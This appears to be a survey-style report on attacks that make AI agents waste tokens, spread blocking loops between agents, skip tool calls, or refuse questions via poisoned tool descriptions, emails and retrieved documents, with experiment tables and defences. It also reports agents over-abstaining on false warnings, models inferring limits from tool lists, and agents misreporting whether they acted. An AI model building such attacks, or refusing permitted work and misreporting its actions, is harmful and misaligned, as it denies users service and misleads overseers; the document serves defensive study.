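*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which the agent still completes the task. The attack gets around the cap on output tokens for a single model call by spreading its work over several calls.

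The attacker in this scenario runs a tool server that the agent connects to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools. The attacker can edit the text that the server shows the model, such as the tool's argument descriptions, status messages and error messages. They can't change the agent, the model or the user's request, and the attack can't begin until the agent chooses the tool for a legitimate reason.

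The altered description tells the model to include a step number and a long list of numbers in each call. The list's only purpose is to make the model write it. If the list is complete and steps remain, the server returns a progress notice that calls for the next step. If the model has shortened the list, the server returns an error notice and the step number does not advance. After the last step, the server returns the real result, unchanged, and the agent answers the user.

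Zhou and colleagues wrote a first version of the server's text by hand and then improved it automatically. They wanted the wording that would produce the most output tokens on average while keeping the task success rate above a set minimum. They searched for it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, which focuses on promising options but keeps trying neglected ones. A language model produced new versions by making one small edit at a time. Each version scored points for getting the agent through the steps in order, and only versions that did so could score more for long lists.

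The researchers tested the attack on six models in a modified version of the agent framework Qwen-Agent. The tasks were 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two collections of requests that require a tool. The second column of each pair in the table gives the share of runs in which the attack worked and the agent still solved the task.

| Model | ToolBench: output tokens, clean → attacked | ToolBench: solved, clean → attacked | BFCL: output tokens, clean → attacked | BFCL: solved, clean → attacked |
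|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 (315×) | 98% → 96% | 195 → 77,052 (395×) | 100% → 94% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 (102×) | 95% → 81% | 770 → 67,585 (88×) | 99% → 83% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 (100×) | 95% → 83% | 389 → 67,656 (174×) | 89% → 83% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 (483×) | 91% → 81% | 87 → 57,255 (658×) | 84% → 78% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 (333×) | 87% → 79% | 157 → 68,464 (436×) | 95% → 76% |
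| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 (66×) | 90% → 84% | 950 → 90,298 (95×) | 98% → 92% |

The paper's headline figure, a 658-fold increase in cost per query, counts output tokens and comes from the model with the shortest normal answers. Under attack, every model wrote about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens, so the multiplier depends mainly on how long the model's normal answers are. The attack used about six tool calls, so each call averaged roughly 9,500 to 15,000 tokens, below the cap of 16,384.

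The context formula suggests that the growth in input tokens can be substantial, though Zhou and colleagues treat it as a secondary effect. If Qwen-3-32B writes 65,000 tokens over six tool calls, each turn adds nearly 11,000 tokens to the context. With a starting context of 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 236,000 input tokens over the six calls and the final answer. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the input costs nearly as much as the output. With caching at a tenth of the input price, the input would cost about a third as much as the output, so whether the effect is secondary depends on the provider's prices.

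The claim that tasks still succeed holds fairly well for Llama-3.3-70B, but less well for some of the other models. The share of solved tasks fell by 2 to 19 percentage points. These falls may overstate the damage, because the figures leave out runs in which the agent ignored the extra steps and answered correctly, which count as failed attacks.

An attacker could get much of this effect with ordinary wording, without the search. The hand-written version produced between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens and succeeded in 50–89% of runs. The search made the attack more reliable and the outputs longer.

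The attack also slowed other users' requests. The researchers ran 25 requests at a time on a machine with eight graphics processors and measured the speed of an ordinary job running alongside them. It fell by about half on average, and in the worst case from 5,093 to 1,738 tokens a second. Each unfinished request occupies memory on the processors, and the attack raised peak memory use from less than 1% to between 35% and 74%. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 561. Every competing request in this test was under attack, so the effect on a service with only a few poisoned requests would be smaller.

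### Why a correct answer hides the attack

Most checks on an agent concern its output. The user reads the answer, a test suite compares it with the expected one, and a safety filter scans it for harmful content. If the tool eventually returns the correct result and the agent reports it, all of these checks pass and the operator's statistics record a completed task. The evidence of an attack is in the token count and the time taken, which may appear only as part of a monthly total.

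Monitors that read the whole run did little better in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The researchers asked the model itself whether it should abort, and gave the full record to two safety classifiers, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The same monitors often flagged decoy puzzles, which other detectors had missed in the OverThink experiments. A puzzle in the middle of a simple request looks out of place, but a tool that requires several steps and a long argument just looks badly designed. The classifiers are also built mainly to detect dangerous content, so they are unlikely to flag a list of numbers.

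The attack is harder to hide from a person who is waiting for the answer. At 80 tokens a second, 65,000 tokens take about 13 and a half minutes to write, and few users would accept that for a simple lookup. The attack is better suited to agents that run in the background, though a program that counts tokens could detect it there too. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, advises security teams to set alerts for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may indicate an injection or a denial-of-service attempt. For this attack, the total number of tokens would probably be a clearer signal than the ratio, because both input and output increase.

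Limits on tokens or tool calls per session also reduced the cost in Zhou and colleagues' tests but didn't prevent the attack. The agent used up most of its allowance, and the attack still often succeeded against most models under tight limits.

### Why controlling a tool is a stronger assumption

To run this attack, somebody has to persuade a user or an operator to install a hostile tool, or take over a tool that people already use. The success rates in *Beyond Max Tokens* apply only after that step. An attack through a web page does not require it, because anyone can publish a page and hope that an agent reads it.

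An attacker who runs a tool server has much more control than one who plants text in a web page. A page is usually fixed text that the model reads once, while a tool server receives every call and can respond to what the model wrote. The server can count steps, reject a shortened list and decide when to release the result. The model also relies on a tool's description to use the tool correctly, so a model that ignores instructions in a web page may still follow a note in the description about which arguments a call must contain.

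Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that in February VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found malicious add-ons for the agent program OpenClaw that posed as legitimate automation packages. The add-ons carried backdoors and software for stealing information, so their makers wanted access or data rather than to run up a large bill. But an attacker who can get such a package installed could use the same route to deliver a tool that wastes resources.

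### Loops that spread from agent to agent

Some systems consist of several agents that send each other messages. One agent might analyse data, for instance, while another writes to customers. Because one agent's message is input to the next, an injected loop can spread from agent to agent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with their email and spreadsheet agents, assuming that the attacker controlled the first agent and wanted to disrupt the second. The loop attack succeeded in 30% of attempts between two email agents, and in 80% when the spreadsheet agent passed its results to an email agent. The spreadsheet agent had ignored every command hidden in its files, but it could still pass an attack to an agent that was easier to mislead. In this test, the attacker had direct access to the spreadsheet agent, which most outsiders would not have.

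In *CORBA* (contagious recursive blocking attacks), Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) built an attack designed to spread between agents. An agent that receives the injected message repeats it, keeps it as its own next instruction and sends it to its neighbours. The agent then does no more useful work, and neither does any neighbour that obeys the message.

The researchers describe the system as a graph whose nodes are agents and whose edges join pairs that can exchange messages. An agent is blocked if, from some time on, it always gives the blocking response. Because that response is a copy of the attack, the attack should reach every agent connected to the first one, directly or through others, after a finite number of steps. This would be certain only if every agent obeyed every time, so the experiments measured how many did.

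They inserted the attack into one randomly chosen agent and repeated each test ten times. For comparison, they used a simpler command for an agent to repeat its last action and ask other agents to do the same. The table shows the results for agents running GPT-4o-mini in networks of different shapes.

| Network shape | Agents blocked by CORBA | Agents blocked by the simpler command | Turns until CORBA reached its peak |
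|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 88% | 43% | 5.7 |
| Cycle | 98% | 52% | 4.4 |
| Tree | 85% | 48% | 5.3 |
| Star | 97% | 73% | 3.7 |
| Random | 73% | 35% | 6.0 |

CORBA spread fastest in the star for every model, which makes sense because all messages pass through one central agent and no two agents are more than two steps apart. GPT-4 agents were somewhat harder to block, with 57% affected in the tree and 92% in the star. In a free conversation among six agents, CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

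CORBA had less of an advantage when all the agents read a shared chat. With ten agents running GPT-4o-mini, it blocked 79% of agents in the AutoGen framework and 92% in Camel, compared with 52% and 64% for the simpler command. With five agents running GPT-3.5-Turbo in AutoGen, it blocked only 22%, while the simpler command blocked 74%. Every agent in a shared chat sees the first message, so a message that copies itself is less useful there than when it has to pass through several agents to reach the rest.

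Zhou, Li and colleagues measured the share of agents that stopped working, not the tokens they used, so their experiments are better evidence of disruption than of token use. They also started with one agent already compromised. To estimate the risk from a poisoned web page, one would have to multiply that share by the chance that the page compromises the first agent. If that chance were 20%, the rate for the loop command in Zhang and colleagues' emails, an attack that then blocks 90% of agents would block 18% on average. This is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different models and commands, but a high rate of spread doesn't imply a high overall risk.

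### A loop without an attacker

The most expensive case in this section was an accident. According to Help Net Security, a later edition of Mandiant's report describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour. The agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted active business transactions.

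Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributed to the same report. The agent was reconciling ledger anomalies for a financial-services company and could read and write the billing databases directly. It came across a corrupted empty value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, and each attempt led to more paid calls. The cause is less certain than the size of the bill, because Churchill's account is second-hand and he writes for a company that runs its own agents.

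The average works out to about $3.30 per call, more than 160 times the $0.02 in Forcepoint's simulation. At that lower price, the same 15,000 calls would have cost $300. An attacker choosing a target would therefore care about what the agent's tools cost as well as how long it can run. The agent also made more than four calls a second, which is fast if a model has to write each call before it is made, so it may have made many calls in parallel or retried some of them in ordinary code. Either way, a limit on the number of model turns might have allowed far more paid calls than its designer expected.

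Nobody injected anything, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed. It does show that an agent in real use can do this much damage in response to an ordinary failure. If Churchill's account of the cause is right, someone who could enter a malformed record into the ledger might have been able to set off the same loop without writing any instructions.

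## How can injected text stop an agent from using a tool or taking an action?

An agent's software runs a tool only when the model writes a call to it, so injected text can stop an agent from searching the web by getting the model to write something other than a search call. The search engine still works for other users, and the agent still has permission to search. Injected text can also make an assistant refuse a whole request, but when it stops only the search, the agent may do most of its job and leave out that one step.

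Injected text can make an agent less likely to use its search tool, but it doesn't change the agent's permissions, so an administrator who checks them will find nothing to restore. The model may search anyway, or start searching again once the text has dropped out of its context. Revoking the permission in software blocks every search, whatever the model writes. A developer can do this by removing the search tool from the list that the model receives or by programming the software to reject every search call, in which case each rejected call leaves an error in the log.

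Defences that inspect proposed actions don't help much when injected text stops the model from writing a tool call, because there is no call to block. *AgentVisor* (2026), for example, defends against attackers who try to make an agent carry out an unauthorized tool call. Some model interfaces let a developer force a call to a particular tool, which could suit a chatbot that should search before every answer. But forcing a payment call would be reckless, because part of the agent's job is to decide whether to pay.

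The attacker also has a wide target, because the attack succeeds if the agent asks a question, answers from memory or finishes early.

### Bing Chat without search

The 2023 experiment in *Not what you've signed up for* tested what NIST (2025) calls inhibiting capabilities. Hidden text told Bing Chat that the usual assistant had broken down and been replaced by a more powerful model that never searched the web, rather than simply forbidding searches. The replacement would supposedly make up answers, present them as search results and avoid offering to look anything up.

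The attack often worked, and the user then received a fluent answer that wasn't based on any search. Bing Chat usually displayed its search terms, so an attentive user might have noticed that they were missing, but little in the answer itself showed that no search had been run.

Another injection used a similar story about a replacement model, which gave very short, uninformative answers and claimed that it couldn't summarise articles or links. The injected text instructed the model to blame technical difficulties if the user asked what was wrong. A user who believes that excuse will wait or report a fault in the product, and has no reason to suspect the web page.

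### Limits that a model infers for itself

Models sometimes withhold answers without being told to. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 factual questions in ten subjects, all answerable from general knowledge. They asked each question once without any tools and once with a tool from the same subject that couldn't help. For example, they paired a general question about weather with a tool for looking up a city's current weather. Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without tools to 63.5% with one.

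| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Trials in which the model called that tool | Correct, unneeded tool plus clarifying instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
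| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite usually failed without calling the tool. It correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the weather tool was available. Llama called the tool more often, in 76% of trials. The worst subjects included integration, where the tool computed definite integrals and the question asked for an indefinite one. This fits the researchers' explanation that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer.

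They then added a four-sentence instruction explaining that tools are optional and don't limit which questions the model may answer. The average rose to 88%, recovering about 70% of the loss. On questions that required the tool, however, the instruction reduced GPT-OSS's rate of tool use from 94% to 72% and its correct answers from 85% to 80%.

The study involved no attacker, and the researchers ran each question only once per condition, mostly on models from 2025. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how much an ordinary configuration choice can limit an assistant. An operator whose assistant starts declining easy questions should check its tool list before looking for injected text. The result also suggests that some models infer a prohibition from very little evidence, so an explicit one in a web page might work well on them, although Paturi and colleagues did not test this.

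### False warnings

An injected claim that a new model has taken over looks suspicious. A fabricated legal hold or compliance problem is more plausible, because agents that send emails, publish documents or pay bills are supposed to pause when they come across a real one. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured how often such fabrications cause over-abstention, which means withholding a legitimate action that the agent should have taken.

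The test used an existing benchmark from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and stop or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a conflict between two records. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a language model judges whether the final reply matches.

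Xiao took the 63 pairs that involve conflicting evidence or a risk that emerges during the work, and added a false warning to the task in each pair where the agent should act. The warning, placed in a document or another free-text field, claimed an urgent compliance hold and forbade anyone to publish, send or submit the item. The official records still showed no reason to stop. Xiao replayed the agent's read calls to make sure the warning would reach the model. The simulated software discarded the added text in 12 pairs, which left 51.

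The notice included a statement that it came from an unauthenticated third party and had not been validated. A real attacker would leave that out, so the test may understate the danger. But Xiao also set a matching flag in the record's metadata, which an attacker who can only submit a document might not be able to do.

Xiao ran three models with their original prompts and again with a "caution-first" instruction. A pair counts as over-abstention if the agent completes the clean task but fails the same task with the false warning. The last column of the table shows this rate divided by the share of clean tasks that the agent completed, because the warning can only cause failure on tasks that the agent would otherwise complete.

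| Model | Over-abstention, original → caution-first | Clean tasks completed, original → caution-first | Share of those tasks lost to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 21.6% → 64.7% | 98% → 90% | 22% → 72% |
| gpt-5.4 | 27.5% → 41.2% | 88% → 71% | 31% → 58% |
| gemini-3-flash | 9.8% → 86.3% | 96% → 96% | 10% → 90% |

The instruction to be cautious turned Gemini 3 Flash from the model most resistant to the attack into the least resistant. In Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain tests, the model completed 91.7% of the tasks in which it should act but handled only 43.6% of those in which it should stop, the widest gap among 17 models. That gap would give a developer good reason to tell the model to be more careful, but doing so would expose it to the attack.

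The instruction reduced GPT-5.4's performance about as much when there was no attacker. The model completed nine fewer of the 51 clean tasks, and the number lost to false warnings rose by seven.

The wording of the operator's instruction probably explains much of the effect. The operator told agents to look for warnings, holds and restrictions before any consequential action, and to stop and ask the user if they found one, so the agents that stopped were largely doing as instructed. A milder instruction might leave them less exposed. Stopping to ask does little harm if somebody is there to answer, but in an unattended overnight job the work doesn't get done.

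In one run with the caution instruction, DeepSeek noticed that the file's metadata listed the document as approved with no restrictions. It pointed out that this contradicted the warning, but followed the warning anyway. On another task with the same instruction, it ran two checks, found that the document was approved, and continued the task.

Xiao also tested whether the agents were responding to the risk or to the wording. In seven tasks, the document was under a litigation hold, and the agent should not have distributed it. One version used emphatic warning language, while the other gave plain facts such as the case number and the date of a subpoena. DeepSeek stopped in every run with the warning but in none with the facts, and in one run it emailed the document to all employees. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95% of runs with the warning and 48% with the facts, and Gemini stopped in 43% and 14%,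 respectively.

An agent that responds mainly to warning words can stop for a fake hold and ignore a real one. But the evidence that agents respond this way is weak. Only DeepSeek showed a statistically significant difference, and it disappeared when Xiao repeated the comparison on publishing tasks. The emphatic version also forbade specific actions, so the agents may have responded to the prohibition rather than the tone.

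### Checking a warning before obeying it

Xiao's remedy, Verify-Before-Abstain, labels each record with how trustworthy its source is and adds a rule to the agent's prompt. Under this rule, if a warning comes only from an unverified source, the agent should look for confirmation in an official record, a verification tool or the content itself. It should stop and alert someone if it finds any; otherwise it should continue with the task and may mention the warning. The agent should also not ignore a real danger just because an unreliable source reported it first.

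Xiao tested the remedy on 15 pairs of document-analysis tasks. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed despite a false warning.

| Model | Original prompt | Caution-first | Verify-Before-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| gpt-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| gemini-3-flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

Most of this recovery reverses the harm from the caution instruction. Compared with the original prompt, the remedy saved three more tasks on DeepSeek, one on GPT-5.4 and none on Gemini. A developer who never added the caution instruction would gain little from the remedy on these tasks.

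With the remedy in place, the agent should still heed genuine holds, and there is some evidence that it does. When Xiao changed the official records to show a revoked approval, the three models correctly stopped in 93–100% of tasks. Falsely labelling the warning as authoritative had little effect on its own. DeepSeek never stopped, GPT-5.4 stopped in 20% of tasks and Gemini in 7%, compared with 0%, 27% and 0% under honest labels. In the run records that Xiao inspected, agents compared the warning with the official metadata.

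These results depend on labels that Xiao supplied, which were correct except in the forgery test. A company would have to build a system that tracks where each piece of text came from, and keep attackers from editing it. It would also need an official record to check claims against, which may not exist for a claim on a public web page. Most conditions had one run per task, and with 15 tasks a single different outcome moves a result by nearly seven percentage points. Xiao ran the comparison between the original and caution-first prompts three times with GPT-5.4, and the effect held up. The model completed 64% of the tasks with a false warning under the original prompt and 31% under caution-first.

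The remedy did worse on 16 publishing tasks. With the added instruction, DeepSeek completed 75% of them despite the false warning, up from 69% under the original prompt, but GPT-5.4 fell from 50% to 38% and Gemini from 81% to 75%. Xiao also tested whether the agents would disclose confidential personal data when the only warning about it came from an unverified source. On seven publishing tasks, the remedy reduced leaks from four to one on Gemini but increased them from two to three on GPT-5.4. These numbers are too small to show whether the remedy makes disclosure more or less likely.

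Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, planted fake reviews that accused taxi drivers, diving centres and other travel businesses of serious safety failures, then asked models to recommend a business. When a quarter of the reviews were fake, the models chose the attacker's listing in 60.4% of queries, compared with 0.7% without the fakes. The rate was only 8.2% when the fakes complained of unethical conduct instead, so the safety claim seems to account for most of the effect. The attack steers the model's choice and does not deny the user a service, but it usually succeeded because the model ruled out the legitimate businesses.

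The reviews contained no commands to the model. One injection detector passed all of them and another passed 78%. When Zendel and colleagues told the models to look for independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. But the fake reviews in that test were not written to get around the rule. An attacker who knew about it could post the same accusation on several sites to make it look independently supported.

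### An invoice that the agent doesn't pay

Suppose an agent pays a company's supplier invoices overnight. It reads each invoice and any related emails, looks up the order in the accounting system, checks that the amounts match, and calls the payment tool. Someone emails the company's invoice inbox, quotes an invoice number and claims that the compliance department has put the payment on hold. The accounting system shows no hold, but the agent relies on the email and doesn't make the payment.

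| Step | Log of a normal run | Log of the run with the false notice |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and emails | Success | Success, with the notice in the returned text |
| Look up the order | Approved, no hold | Approved, no hold |
| Match the amounts | Passed | Passed |
| Pay the supplier | $8,000 sent | No entry |
| Final message | Invoice paid | Invoice on hold for compliance review |
| Run status | Completed | Completed |

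The log shows no errors because every call the agent made succeeded. The run probably cost about the same as usual, so alerts for failures or high spending would not go off. If an administrator had revoked the agent's permission to pay, the log would show a rejected payment call, but here it shows no payment call at all. The only trace of the cause is one email among many, and even that is missing if the log records the names of the tool calls but not the text they returned.

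The agent's final message is also unreliable. On AgentAbstain tasks in which stopping was correct, Liu and colleagues found that agents did not act but failed to say so clearly in 17.8% of runs. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed they had not. An investigator should check the payments before trusting the agent's account of them.

To find a missing action, software needs an independent record of what should have happened. The accounting system has one:

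missing payments = approved invoices now due − invoices paid − invoices officially on hold

A script can make this comparison every morning without a language model. An attacker who can only send emails can't change any of the three lists, so the false hold would delay the payment by at most a day if someone acts on the result.

With Verify-Before-Abstain, the agent could avoid even that delay. It would find that the hold appears only in an email, pay the invoice and mention the notice. But the procedure would go wrong if a supplier sent a genuine warning that criminals had altered the bank details on its invoices, and nobody had updated the accounting system yet.

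Whether to pause depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is genuine, *L* the loss from making a payment that should have stopped, and *D* the cost of delaying a legitimate one. Pausing is worthwhile when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*

If *L* is $8,000 and *D* is a late fee of $40, the agent should pause whenever *q* is above about 0.5%. Even a warning that is almost certainly fake can therefore justify a pause, so telling agents to be less cautious isn't enough. Checking an official record takes little effort and makes *q* much easier to estimate. Without that check, the attacker can send the same email about 500 invoices and cost the company $20,000 in late fees. Somebody would probably notice the pattern at that scale, but only if the agent reports the holds.

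## How can injected text make an assistant refuse to answer at all?

Injected text can make an assistant decline a whole question, whereas a false compliance notice can stop one payment while the agent continues its other work. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. A refusal suits this purpose better than a false answer because assistants often decline questions for ordinary reasons and a user can't fact-check a refusal.

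### Two conditions for success

Many assistants answer questions from a store of documents, such as a company's customer feedback or a copy of Wikipedia, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An embedding model converts every document and question into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software picks the *k* documents (often five) whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds those documents to the language model's input.

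An attacker who can add a document to the store needs two things to happen. The software must retrieve the document for the question, and the model must then refuse because of it:

*P*(blocked) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(refusal, if retrieved)

If the software retrieves the document for 80% of the questions and the model refuses in 60% of those cases, the attack blocks 48% of the questions. A document that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but gives the model no reason to refuse. Adding a reason can make the document less similar to the question, so the software retrieves it less often.

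### Blocker documents

Shafran and colleagues call a document of this kind a blocker. Each of their blockers began with the exact question it targeted. With this opening, the system retrieved the blockers for their target questions more than 97% of the time and never for other questions. The rest of the blocker had to make the model refuse even though it also read four genuine documents, which might contain the answer.

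The simplest version told the model to ignore the other documents and give a stock refusal. The main method started with 50 meaningless tokens instead of an instruction and replaced them one at a time. It asked the system the question after each change and kept the version whose reply came closest to a chosen refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which models the system uses, but has to keep editing the document and querying the system. A search took 160 rounds on average, with 32 new candidates in each, or roughly 5,000 questions.

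The researchers tested six open models on 100 questions from each of two collections, Natural Questions (Wikipedia) and MS MARCO (web pages). They counted a question as blocked if the system answered it before they added the document but not afterwards. The table gives the results for Natural Questions with a retriever called Contriever.

| Model | "Not enough information": instruction | "Not enough information": search | "Unsafe to answer": instruction | "Unsafe to answer": search |
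|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 61% | 80% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87% | 60% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 45% | 82% | 51% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 34% | 21% | 45% |

The plain instruction worked better on every model when the refusal cited a lack of information. The search was more consistent, blocking 28% to 73% of questions across all settings. Shafran and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the blocking passages, but these usually did worse than either method, and GPT-4 sometimes refused to write them.

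Documents from the search worked poorly on other models, blocking at most 19% of questions on the other small models and at most 13% on larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also ran the search directly against three commercial models, using only ten questions. The resulting documents blocked 30% of the questions on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 10% on GPT-4o.

Rephrasing the user's question was an effective defence. On Llama-2-7B with the other retriever, GTR, it reduced the share of blocked questions from 60% to 10%. The system still retrieved the document 68% of the time, so if only retrieval had changed, the attack would have blocked about 42%. Most of the protection therefore came from the second condition, because the search had fitted the tokens to one exact wording of the question. However, 5–14% of questions that the clean system had answered went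 unanswered after rephrasing.

The meaningless tokens are also easy to detect. Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model, and it averaged 291 for the blockers and 16 for genuine documents. Retrieving more documents was a less reliable defense. Going from three documents to ten reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

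Shafran and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two ways of training models to ignore instructions in data. On a Mistral model, StruQ reduced the plain instruction's success rate from 70% to 20%, but the success rate of the text found by search rose from 35% to 50%. SecAlign reduced the rates to 0% for the plain instruction and 5% for the search text. Each test had 20 questions, so the rise from 35% to 50% is a difference of three questions, but it makes sense that training a model to ignore commands helps less against text that contains none.

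### A document that waits for a word

A blocker document works for one question, and the attacker has to guess that question's wording. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) instead tied the document to a trigger word, such as a brand name, so that it would affect any question containing that word.

Repeating the trigger word many times didn't get the document retrieved, so the researchers took a set of unrelated questions, made a copy of each with the trigger word added, and adjusted the document's opening tokens to bring it closer to the copies and further from the originals. This requires access to the retriever's internals, which an attacker has if the application uses a public retriever. Once the document was retrieved, a plain command was enough to make the assistant refuse.

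The tests used MS MARCO questions that mention the iPhone, Netflix or Spotify, with 25 questions per brand, and each test was repeated three times. The software failed to retrieve the document for at most 9.3% of the questions. The table averages the results for the three brands.

| Model | Refusals without attack | Refusals under attack | Net share of answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51% | 91% | 81% |
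| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemma-7B | 55% | 77% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 83% | 81% |

The last column is the rise in refusals divided by the share of questions that the model answered without the attack. This makes the results easier to compare with those for blocker documents, which exclude questions that the clean system couldn't answer. The two Gemma models refused about half the questions even without the attack, so their refusal rates under attack exaggerate the attack's effect. In the worst case, Gemma-7B refused 67% of the Spotify questions under attack and 57% without it.

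The attack was weaker on larger models, with refusal rates of 51–68% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11–25% on GPT-4. There is no comparison with refusal rates without the attack, so the true effect may be smaller. The paper's conclusion also mentions refusals on Nvidia's Chat with RTX, but the experiments described in the paper made that product express a biased opinion and reveal retrieved documents.

### Text that resembles a forbidden request

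Attackers can exploit the training that makes models refuse dangerous requests. MutedRAG, the attack in *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), plants a forbidden request in a document so that the model's guardrails make it refuse the user's harmless question. Harmful text can also cause refusals without containing a request. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that models sometimes refused harmless questions when the retrieved documents contained harmful material. The effect depended on the amount of harmful text, its arrangement, the subject and the model.

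In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated several of these attacks on newer models and added their own, TabooRAG. It plants a document describing a false risk that would make it improper to answer the question. In their example, the user asks who someone is, and the planted document describes a court order protecting that person's identity, without telling the model to refuse.

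A language model drafts each document in the style of an encyclopedia or a legal record. A test retriever has to rank the draft among the top three documents, and a test model has to refuse to answer the question after reading it. If either check fails, the writing model tries again with a record of what went wrong. The attacker never queries the real system. Each document took nine model calls on average, compared with 3,913 for the search that Shafran and colleagues used.

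The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions. WDoS, an attack from 2025, combines a safety warning about the retrieved text with an instruction to refuse. The last column shows what remained after Prompt-Guard, a small model that detects injections, screened new documents before they entered the store.

| Attack | Retrieved | Questions blocked | Blocked if retrieved | Questions blocked after screening |
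|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker from search | 96% | 21.5% | 22% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG | 94% | 5.6% | 6% | 0.0% |
| WDoS | 36% | 25.0% | 69% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 82% | 76.3% | 93% | 73.1% |

The fourth column, the third divided by the second, shows why the older attacks fell short. The software nearly always retrieved the MutedRAG document, but GPT-5.2 ignored the forbidden request in it. The same attack blocked 74.8% of questions on the older Llama-3-8B. WDoS warnings often caused a refusal, but the software seldom retrieved them. On the HotpotQA collection, the software always retrieved the WDoS document, and the attack blocked 87.7% of questions until Prompt-Guard removed it entirely.

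TabooRAG documents also transferred between models much better than the earlier blockers. Documents built with Llama-3-8B as the test model blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers having similar rules about what a model should refuse, so risky-looking text that makes one model refuse tends to make others refuse too.

None of the six defences tested on GPT-5.2 worked well on all three question collections. Rephrasing the question reduced the attack's success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS MARCO, but made almost no difference on the other two. A fake-news classifier reduced it from 76.3% to 53.7% on Natural Questions but had little effect on MS MARCO. Asking for a second opinion on each refusal lowered the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, probably because the injected document supplies a plausible reason for refusing. Better retrieval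 often made the attack stronger, because the document is relevant to the question.

The fabricated details seem to matter mainly for getting past a plausibility check. When Li and colleagues left out the specific files, events and dates, the check rejected about 85% of the documents and the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 11%. But the documents that passed caused refusals about as often as the detailed ones.

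These results come from test systems that the researchers built, and the attacker knew each question in advance. GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents and judged which replies counted as refusals, although people checked some of its judgments. An operator who counts refusals could miss other attacks. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes documents designed to produce replies that acknowledge the question but never answer it.

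### Filters that end the conversation

A refusal can also come from software outside the model. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot stopped when the name "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in a prompt, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, described an error message that forced the user to open a new chat. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* lists five more names and attributes the errors to hard-coded filters. Willison (2024) noted that many of the people named had complained about false claims ChatGPT had made about them. He also noted that OpenAI's developer interface was unaffected, which suggests the filter was part of the consumer app.

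OpenAI first gave a general statement about protecting people's privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake and that the company had fixed the error, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the AI Incident Database. A New York Times article in the same database reports that other names still stopped the chatbot after the fix.

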